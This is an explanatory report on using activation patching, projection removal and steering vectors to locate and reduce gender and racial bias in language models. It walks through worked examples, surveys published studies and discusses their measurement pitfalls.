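# Control vectors and activation patching as tools for changing bias in language models

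## Bias in a language model and what can be changed inside it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of human writing, and the models reproduce patterns in that writing, including stereotypes. A model may rate a job application differently when the applicant's name is changed, or give a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite. The usual remedies are to reword the prompt or train the model further. A third option is to edit the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another, mainly to find where a bias is carried. A control vector, which many papers call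 a "steering vector", shifts the numbers along a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour.

### From a prompt to a probability

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a fairly ordinary design in the Llama family, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A prompt of twenty tokens produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers, and a researcher with access to the model can overwrite any of them.

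Each layer does two things. First, its attention heads bring in context: as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, a head gives weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from them and writes the result at the current position. Then a feed-forward block transforms each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there before. Leaving aside some rescaling,

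activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

and the running total is the residual stream. The addition matters a good deal for what follows. It lets a researcher break the final result into contributions from separate components, and it means that a change to the stream at layer 10 passes on to layer 11 and everything after it.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It uses the final token because only that position has access to the whole prompt. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The ratio between two probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their logits. If the prompt is "The nurse said that" and the logit for "she" is 2 higher than the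 logit for "he", then "she" is about 7.4 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4). Many bias experiments consist of measuring a gap like this and trying to close it.

### Directions and projections

One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction as another arrow in that space, usually scaled to length one. Their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is the distance that the activation extends along the direction. It is positive when the activation extends the same way as the direction, negative when it extends the opposite way, and zero when the two are at right angles. Multiplying the direction by this number gives the projection, the part of the activation that lies along the direction.

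Projection removal is the simplest way to take something out of an activation. It subtracts the activation's projection onto a chosen direction. For example, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the projection is (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a dot product of zero with the direction. If that direction represented "female as opposed to male", the subtraction would remove the activation's component along it and keep the rest.

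Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for editing model internals, that networks hold more features than they have neurons by storing them along *nearly* perpendicular directions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, some concepts overlap, and pushing activations along one concept's direction also changes any concept that overlaps with it.

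### Several things called bias

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups, rooted in history and unequal power. They divide its harms into representational ones, such as stereotyping and derogatory language, and allocational ones, where people lose out through direct or indirect discrimination. Researchers who work on activations study both kinds of harm, and they also use "bias" for behaviours that involve no social group.

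Stereotyped association is the most heavily studied of these behaviours. StereoSet, a common test, supplies a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "He doesn't speak English" than to a continuation in which the neighbour went to college and teaches. Unequal decisions occur when a model responds differently to two loan or job applications that are identical apart from the applicant's name, gender or race. Political slant is a left or right lean in what a model writes about contested questions. Some errors come from irrelevant cues, as when a model favours an answer option because of its place in the list, or overlooks a fact because it is in the middle of a long document.

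A model can show one of these biases without another. It could choose stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options equally often on StereoSet and still score one of two otherwise identical applicants lower, because StereoSet doesn't test decisions about people. It could also write "she" for nearly every nurse and approve men's and women's loans at the same rate. Gallegos and colleagues caution that the harms are not independent, since stereotypes can contribute to discrimination. That is a reason to measure both, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

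There is also no neutral definition of "unbiased". Group fairness, as Gallegos and colleagues define it, requires that |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups G and G′, where M is a chosen statistic, such as an approval rate or an error rate, and ε is the largest acceptable gap. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar with respect to the task get similar outcomes. These requirements can conflict. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns over $50,000, and 60% of one group but only 40% of another does. Applicants with the same income always get the same decision, but the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, and closing that gap would mean treating some people with equal incomes differently. StereoSet, a stereotype test, has a different target that doesn't involve qualifications, which is an even split between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations.

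Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, use "gender bias" for any difference in a model's predictions that arises from how it represents femininity and masculinity, and they state that such a difference may or may not be harmful. This definition seems sensible, but it leaves others to decide which differences should be removed.

### Concepts as directions

Control vectors rest on the assumption that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in activation space. The idea predates large language models and comes from word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. In these embeddings, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic produces the analogy in its title.

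"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) examined gender bias in a 300-dimensional word embedding trained on Google News. It computed the difference between the two vectors in each of ten pairs, such as she/he and woman/man, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. Occupations followed gender stereotypes along the she–he axis, with homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end and maestro, skipper and protégé at the "he" end. The main remedy was projection removal, applied only to words that ought to be neutral, so "receptionist" lost its gender component while "queen" kept it. A second step made neutral words equally distant from both members of pairs like grandmother and grandfather. Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit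 and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed a subtler problem, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". The edit improved this example, but they had no ground truth to check whether it reduced indirect bias in general.

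Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) concluded in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this method mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from the original embedding and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most pairs of words, so "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

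Gonen and Goldberg's experiments show that gender information survives in these vectors after the gender component is set to zero, and that a new classifier trained on them could pick it up. They worried that a résumé screener could learn to favour men from stereotypical cues without ever using gender explicitly. They did not build one, so their experiments leave open how much discrimination would follow in practice. Still, a gender component of zero does not show that the bias is gone, and that inference is no safer in a larger model.

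*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that papers often run together. The first is that a simple linear readout can recover a feature from the activations. The second is that the model uses that representation to produce its output, which only an intervention can test. The survey also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version; several models, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. The survey proposes that every claim about linear representation should name its model, layer, feature and dataset.

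Lee and colleagues list gender among the features with evidence for a linear representation, but the studies behind that entry tested different things. One turned nouns like "king" into "queen" in Llama 2 7B, and another examined gender bias in sentences about nurses in Claude 3 Sonnet. Success in changing the nouns is weak evidence about gender bias. For political perspective, their evidence comes from three models with 7 billion parameters each.

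Cyberey and colleagues tested in eight open models whether gender can be read from the activations and whether the model uses it. They prompted each model to name the gender in a sentence, and subtracted the probability of a male answer from that of a female one. The activation's projection on their best gender vector correlated with this difference at 0.85 to 0.98. Removing the projection reduced the typical size of the difference in every model, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B, so the answers depend at least partly on it. These are impressive results for a single direction, but the task is explicitly about gender, and Cyberey and colleagues assumed from the start that one feminine–masculine axis would be enough.

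Researchers only partly understand why training produces directions at all. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, within a simplified mathematical model, that linear structure follows from learning which outputs go with which contexts. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing theory covers only a model's last layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

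### Two ways to edit activations

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one controlled detail, such as two loan applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The researcher runs the model on the first application and saves its activations, then runs it on the second, replacing the activation at one chosen place with the saved one and letting the run continue. If the decision moves towards the one the first application received, that place carries information on which the decision depends. Repeating this across layers and tokens produces a map of such places. Activation patching and steering vectors are often used in sequence. For example, *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of positive and negative sentiment, uses such a map to pick the layer from which to extract a steering vector. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*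 (2026) notes that patching results depend on the choice of prompts and on how the output is measured.

The researcher prepares a control vector beforehand, so using it requires no second run. The vector is most often made by averaging the activations over one group of prompts and subtracting the average over a contrasting group. While the model processes a new prompt, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream, scaled to set the strength, or uses its direction for projection removal. Another method, affine editing, sets the activation's component along that direction to a chosen value, such as the midpoint between the two groups. All of these are reversible because they don't change the weights.

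Prompting is easier than using control vectors or activation patching because it only requires writing an instruction. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested prompts including one that begins "Please respond without gender stereotypes or bias". Prompting works only as far as the model follows the instruction. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which takes training data and more computation but has a lasting effect. Zhang and colleagues rate weight updates as the stronger and more persistent form of control, and say that editing activations takes little computation but is more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Both activation methods require access to a model's internals, so an outside auditor who can only send text to a commercial model cannot use them.

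The method that Chand and colleagues call "Activation Patching" computes a bias direction and subtracts each activation's projection on it at the model's last five layers. Their "Logit Steering" does the same subtraction only at the second-to-last layer. Neither method copies activations from another run, so strictly speaking neither is patching, and both belong with control vectors. The distinction matters because copying an activation between runs tests whether a particular place carries the bias, while subtracting a direction tests what the model does without that direction. From here on, this report uses "activation patching" only for copying activations from one run to another, and calls Chand and colleagues' method "projection removal at five layers".

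## Activation patching: finding where a bias is carried

Suppose a model prefers "she" after "The nurse said that" and "he" after "The doctor said that". Only the occupation differs between the prompts, so it must cause the difference in output. Activation patching shows which of the model's activations carry the occupation's effect to the final prediction.

### The procedure

Each experiment uses a contrast pair, two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. The model runs unaltered on both the source prompt and the destination prompt. It then runs on the destination prompt again with an activation copied from the source run. Comparing the third output with the first two shows how far the patch moved the prediction.

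The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts of the model that track language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. Swapping "nurse" for "doctor" traces every difference between the two jobs, including pay and training as well as gender. Swapping Emily for Jamal on a job application changes both the applicant's apparent gender and race. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens so that their positions match.

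A researcher can patch the residual stream at one layer and token, or something smaller, such as one attention head's output or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components. The most specific version, path patching, lets the copied activation affect only one chosen later component, which shows whether the patched component directly affects the later one.

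The following numbers are illustrative. The output measure is the log-odds of "she" over "he", which is the gap between their logits. It is 2.0 in the nurse run and −1.0 in the doctor run. The researcher copies one attention head's output from the doctor run into the nurse run, and the log-odds fall to 0.5. The share of the difference that this head carries is

(patched − destination) / (source − destination) = (0.5 − 2.0) / (−1.0 − 2.0) = 0.5

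or half. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale their results in the same way, so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch fully reproduced the source run's result. The shares of different components need not add up to 1. If a head at layer 5 passes a gender signal to a head at layer 10, patching either of them picks up the same signal.

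### Towards the biased run and away from it

Suppose a hiring model scores a woman's application lower than an identical one from a man. Copying an activation from the model's run on the woman's application into its run on the man's tests whether that activation is enough to lower the score. Copying the activation in the other direction tests whether the low score depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test "denoising" and the second "noising". These names are confusing in bias research because the "clean" run is the one that shows the behaviour under study, which here is the biased run on the woman's application.

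Patching in the two directions can give different results, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. For example, two attention heads might both respond to the applicant's gender. If the model lowers the score only when both heads signal a woman (an AND gate), copying one head's output from the woman's run into the man's run does nothing, but copying one from the man's run into the woman's run removes the penalty. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), patching one head in the man's run can create the penalty, but patching one in the woman's run doesn't remove it, because the other head still lowers her score.

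In both of these cases, patching in one direction shows no effect at a head that matters. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that if a patch changes nothing, the relevant information was somewhere else. Large effects can also mislead. Replacing the final token's activation after the last layer always reproduces the source run's prediction, wherever the bias began.

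### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, connected patching to an older problem in statistics. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, some of the drug's effect on their health comes through the aspirin. In a language model, the changed word corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin. This gives three quantities:

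- The total effect is the change in output when the researcher changes the prompt and lets everything else follow.
- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays the same but the component takes the value it would have under the other prompt. This is an ordinary patch.
- The direct effect is the change when the prompt changes but the component keeps its original value.

In the illustrative example, changing "nurse" to "doctor" has a total effect of −3.0 on the log-odds, and the indirect effect through the head is −1.5. Measuring the direct effect requires another run, which uses the doctor prompt but keeps the head's output from the nurse run. If the log-odds in that run are 0.5, the direct effect is also −1.5, and the two effects add up to the total. If they are −0.8, the direct effect is −2.8, and the sum is −4.3, which is larger in magnitude than the total. In that case, patching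 the head's doctor output into the nurse run produces half the total effect, but restoring its nurse output in the doctor run changes the log-odds by only 0.2. Other components can evidently produce most of the same effect without the head, as in the OR gate.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to GPT-2, a family of models that is tiny by current standards. They filled 17 templates such as "The nurse said that" with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, then replaced each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. They measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in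 this ratio, which in this example is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The average over all professions was 112 in GPT-2 small but only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect came from training.

In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of the neurons at the profession's position changed the output as much as patching all of them. To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", swapped "she" for "he", and patched the weights that determine how much the last word draws on each earlier one. Patching ten of the model's 144 heads had the same effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

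These fractions are small, but 57% of the selected neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Patching a word's embedding is close to replacing the word, so a strong effect there is expected. The choice of replacement words is a bigger problem, because "man" takes the pronoun "he" by definition. The selected neurons may just match pronouns to nouns, and disabling them could damage an ability the model needs.

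Vig and colleagues also concluded that neurons amplify one another. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, while patching them together produced an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap could come from measuring bias as a ratio, because changes to a ratio multiply. If a thousand neurons each raised the ratio by 0.5%, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by 147, even without amplifying one another. Vig and colleagues report similar results with other measures, so this may not be the whole explanation.

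### Gendered wording

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied a less obvious bias, in how models respond to users' writing styles. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in a more direct style and in a style with more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and uses of "we", which earlier research associates with women. Four models tended to answer the hedged requests in simpler language. Asking the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name made no significant difference.

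To find where Llama-3.2-3B represents these styles, Van Koevering and Field trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. The best probe for style, at layer 5, was 98.8% accurate, while the best for the gender of the name reached 71.7%. For 1,034 pairs of prompts, they then patched each of the model's 28 layers by copying activations from the direct version into the hedged version. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions for the next token. The KL divergence between probability distributions P and Q is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all tokens, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. Patching layers 0 to 7 produced the highest average divergences, 6.4 to 6.6, and they suggest these early layers as targets for reducing the bias.

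The patching results are weaker evidence for a location than they first appear. The average was still 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22, and the standard deviations in the top-ranked layers were 3.4 to 3.7, so there is a gentle slope rather than a clear peak. KL divergence also ignores the direction of a change, so it would be as high if the patch made the model produce gibberish as if it made the model respond as it does to the direct prompt. The two versions of a prompt often differ in length, so their positions don't match exactly. The next token is also a poor measure of the style of a whole letter.

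Van Koevering and Field also tried a control vector at layer 5. A moderate push towards the hedged style produced hedging, but the same push towards the direct style damaged the formatting. Doubling the strength in either direction reduced the output to repeated words. The style was evidently not easy to edit at this layer, even though a probe worked well there.

### Models that read images

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked models questions of the form "Is there a female firefighter in the photo?" and then swapped the gender word. At each layer, they replaced the activations from the swapped question with a blend that was 40% original and 60% swapped. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, on one of their two photo collections, patching accounted for 33% of the total effect at the first language layer and 65% at the last. In InstructBLIP-7B, the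 layers that process the image contributed almost nothing when the question named an occupation, but they dominated when it did not. Patching results from one type of prompt therefore may not describe the model in general.

Zhao and colleagues attribute about a third of the total effect to LLaVA-1.5's vision layers, which is hard to accept. The model processes the image before combining it with the question, so swapping the gender word should leave the activations in these layers unchanged, and replacing those activations should have no effect. The result suggests that their procedure picked up something besides the gender word. They also caution that their figures describe the effect of forcibly replacing activations, since their statistical estimates of the effect that passes through the layers naturally were close to zero.

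They then scaled down weights at six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B to test whether the patching map helps to choose where to intervene. The correlation between a layer's patching effect and the resulting change in bias was only 0.33. Layer 16 had the second-largest patching effect of the six, but scaling down its weights barely changed the bias score. Six layers are too few to establish much, and scaling down weights is a cruder edit than a control vector. Still, anyone who uses patching to pick a layer for steering should test that layer directly.

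### What can mislead

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". A patch causes the change that follows it, but the interpretation of that change depends on how the researcher set up the experiment.

The output measure matters a lot. If "she" and "he" are the only options, the illustrative log-odds of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 correspond to probabilities for "she" of 88%, 62% and 27%. The same patch then accounts for 42% of the difference in probability, instead of half the difference in log-odds. A patch in the other direction that also ended at 0.5 would account for 58%. Zhang and Nanda prefer the difference between logits, partly because probabilities can hide components that make the correct answer less likely. In one of their tests on GPT-2 small, the correct name started with a probability of 0.03, which left almost no room for it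 to fall, and they missed a head known to lower it. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they used probabilities. Every layer seemed to have the same effect, and the differences appeared only with logits.

Logit differences can also mislead when a patch damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such damage tends to flatten the model's predictions, which shrinks the gap between any two answers. In a bias experiment, this would look like reduced bias, because "she" and "he" become equally likely when the model no longer predicts either of them well. Checking each logit separately, and whether a pronoun is still a likely next word, guards against this error.

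Another danger is that patching can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Some early experiments added random noise to a word's embedding instead of swapping the word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend swapping words because both prompts are then ordinary text.

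Patching can create an unnatural activation even when it combines activations from ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but if it activates a pathway that normal text never uses, the patch can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

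In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four models to test whether researchers could detect them. On prompts like "The king from Paris said that", the patches that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others, so measuring this distance does not help detect them. The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, although this check can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task relied on out-of-range activity, but only with a restricted method for patching learned subspaces.

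When researchers disable an attention head, later heads sometimes make up for part of the lost effect, about 70% in a finding that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. A head that normally adds 1.0 to the log-odds would then appear to add only 0.3. A small patching effect is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

Patching one component at a time also leaves open whether its effect would stay the same if another component changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure this directly for two components, A and B:

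interaction = output with both patched − output with only A patched − output with only B patched + output with neither patched

When only component A is patched, the researcher holds component B at its original value instead of letting it respond to A. If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. For pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small that help to predict a name, the interaction was typically 2.6% of the later head's usual effect, although the largest value in a typical run was 17%. These effects are close to additive, but the evidence comes from one well-studied task in a small model, so researchers who plan to edit several components at once should test them together.

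### A cheaper approximation

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and exact patching needs at least one run for each head or pair tested. Larger models have many more components. Attribution patching reduces the cost by using the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each number in an activation changes:

estimated effect = (source activation − destination activation) · gradient at the destination activation

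where the dot stands for the dot product. For example, if the source activation is (1.5, 1.0), the destination activation is (1.0, 2.0) and the gradient is (2.0, 0.5), the difference is (0.5, −1.0) and the estimated effect is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every activation at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching each component in the model.

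The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the destination activation and the source activation. This works well when the two are close together, but it can fail badly when they are not. For instance, if an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one word, a small change barely affects it and the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might redirect the head to a different word. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends using the approximation to find promising components and then checking them with exact patching. This removes false alarms but misses components that the approximation wrongly placed near zero, so it helps to run exact patches on some low-ranked components too.

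## Changing decisions by swapping or averaging activations

Patching an activation to locate gender or race inside a model also changes the model's output, so the same operation can be used to change its decisions. However, copying a whole activation also transfers everything else it encodes about the source prompt. This can be reduced by using a source prompt that contains almost nothing except the attribute, or by copying only the part of the activation that represents the attribute.

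### Changing a patient's gender

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of an invented patient with a given disease. The model made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The American figures they cite are about 76% and 64%. Their source prompt for patching was "The patient is Male".

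At each layer, they copied the feed-forward output for the word "Male" into the vignette prompt, one token at a time. They scored each patch as

(probability of "Male" after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

so a rise from 0.10 to 0.55 scores 0.5. The highest scores came from layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name.

Copying the activation unchanged did not change the patient's gender, but multiplying it by 2 or more made the patient male in all 1,000 vignettes for each disease. In one example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, 42, became Mr. John Smith, 45, with the same history of hypertension and diabetes. An outside model, Llama-3.1-8B, could predict the patched text about as well as the original. This tests fluency and would not reveal a changed medical history, so the evidence that little else changed comes mostly from examples like Ms. Johnson's.

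The patch controls gender but does not correct the bias. About 24% of people with multiple sclerosis are men, so patching moved the share of men in the vignettes from 18 points too low (6%) to 76 points too high (100%). A realistic mix would require patching only some of the vignettes, or finding a patch strength that makes the model less certain of the patient's gender.

The gender signal seems fairly general. Ahsan and colleagues got the same result with an activation from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer. They then scaled that activation by 5 and tried it on sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". It changed the pronoun from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences.

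Race was harder to control than gender. OLMo made 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 21% in American data. At layer 4, an unscaled patch for "Hispanic" made 98% of the patients Hispanic, but one for "Caucasian" made only 13% Caucasian. The patch for "African American" reached 72% unscaled, 88% at double strength and 53% at five times the strength, so increasing the strength too far can weaken the effect. Patching several neighbouring layers together often helped, and Ahsan and colleagues concluded from this that the model spreads information about race over more places than information about gender.

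They also used patches to measure bias in clinical decisions. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and patched in "Male" or "Female" at the last token of the prompt. OLMo judged the patient to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with the female patch. In the same test for race, the gap between Black and white patients was 8.25 points, although it varied a lot with the wording of the question (a standard deviation of 5.8). Naming the group in the prompt instead of patching gave gaps of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. These gaps don't show which answers were wrong, since the true risk could differ between groups.

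In a second test, the model listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The correct diagnosis moved by an average of 0.24 places between male and female patches, and 0.08 places between Black and white patches. Both differences were statistically significant but tiny, and each comes from a single medical case.

### Adding race instead of removing it

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, used a swap to make race *more* prominent. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "revolver" and "wallet". The model matched "black" with the negative word 97.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random matching. Other tests suggested that it was treating "black" and "white" as colours. When the researchers replaced the two words' activations with ones from the prompt "Race: black and white", the figure fell to 71.2%. The swap worked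 best in early layers.

Their explanation is that the model's safety training takes effect only when the model represents race. This is plausible, but a patch that merely scrambled the two words would also move the result towards 50%. If they are right, deleting race from a model's activations could make some biases worse.

### Distributed alignment search

In a hiring prompt, the final token's activation can carry an applicant's experience along with their race. Copying all of it into another applicant's run would transfer both. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn which part to copy. It works as follows:

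1. Rotate the activations from the source and destination runs into a new set of coordinates. This loses no information.
2. Copy some of the coordinates from the source to the destination.
3. Rotate the result back and let the model finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the one expected if only the chosen property had changed, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. The model's own weights stay fixed.

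Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that outputs "yes" only when both of its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, and outputs "yes" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should change the output to "yes", but copying only the first hidden number from (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "no". The copy fails because each hidden number mixes both inputs. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating again gives a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs "yes".

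In the original method, the researcher must choose how many coordinates to copy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number during training.

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test swaps after which the model gives the expected answer. An IIA of 100% means that the subspace behaved as the hypothesis predicted in every swap tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the subspace will do so on other prompts.

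### Averaging out race in admissions and hiring

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) applied DAS to two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They invented applicants for 20 universities and 40 jobs. Each profile had randomly chosen qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No". In admissions, Gemma accepted 62% of white, 58% of Asian, 52% of Latino and 50% of Black applicants.

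The BiasScore measures how much a model's decisions vary with the race suggested by a person's name. Each profile, or set of qualifications, gets four decisions, one per race. The score is the standard deviation of these four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. Four identical decisions give 0, a three-to-one split gives 43.3 and a two-to-two split gives 50. Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means that the decision depended on the name for about 27% to 31% of profiles.

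Instructions did not solve the problem. Adding "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised Gemma's admissions score to 19.60 and lowered its acceptance rate by 25 points. With the same sentence added, Llama accepted nearly everyone.

To find a race subspace, Nguyen and Tan trained DAS on pairs of applicants. If *t* is the applicant under consideration and *s* is the source of the swap, the new activation is

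H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P·H(s)

where P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, and P⊥ keeps only the part outside it. The expected answer is the one the model gives when it reads *t*'s qualifications under *s*'s name. In one training pair, the model accepts Scott, who has a grade average of 3.46 and eight clubs, but rejects the same profile under the name Deandre. The source is a different Deandre with much weaker qualifications. A successful swap has to change the answer to "No" by transferring what the name conveys, without transferring the poor grades.

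The best IIA for Gemma was 85% in admissions, at layer 10, and 84% in hiring, at layer 12, both at the final token. Chance is about 50% because Nguyen and Tan balanced the expected answers. These are strong results, but "race subspace" may be too narrow a label. The pairs exchange whole names, so the subspace could also encode gender or how common a name is. The subspace is also large, at 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions.

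Nguyen and Tan then tried two edits that don't need a specific source applicant. The first replaces the race part of the activation with its average over all races. The second deletes the race part, which is projection removal with 500 directions instead of one. As controls, they averaged the *entire* activation over a batch of applicants, and deleted a random 500-dimensional subspace. Each cell below gives the BiasScore, then the change in the overall acceptance rate in percentage points.

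| Edit | Gemma, admissions | Gemma, hiring | Llama, admissions | Llama, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 8.55 | 14.20 | 26.79 |
| Average the race part | 5.75 (+5.0) | 5.31 (+2.3) | 9.58 (+1.1) | 37.84 (−12.5) |
| Delete the race part | 2.60 (+7.6) | 0.00 (−64.4) | 9.48 (−12.7) | 0.00 (−69.4) |
| Average the entire activation | 11.94 (−0.8) | 29.30 (−23.8) | 30.22 (+21.8) | 25.01 (+9.1) |
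| Delete a random subspace | 0.00 (−55.4) | 0.00 (−64.4) | 1.10 (−51.5) | 0.00 (−69.3) |

A model can get a BiasScore near zero without making useful decisions. Deleting the race part produced a perfect score in hiring because Gemma rejected every applicant, and a random deletion did the same in both tasks. This probably happens because deletion sets a quarter of the activation's dimensions to zero, which may be far from anything the model normally computes. Averaging keeps a typical value and removes only the differences between applicants.

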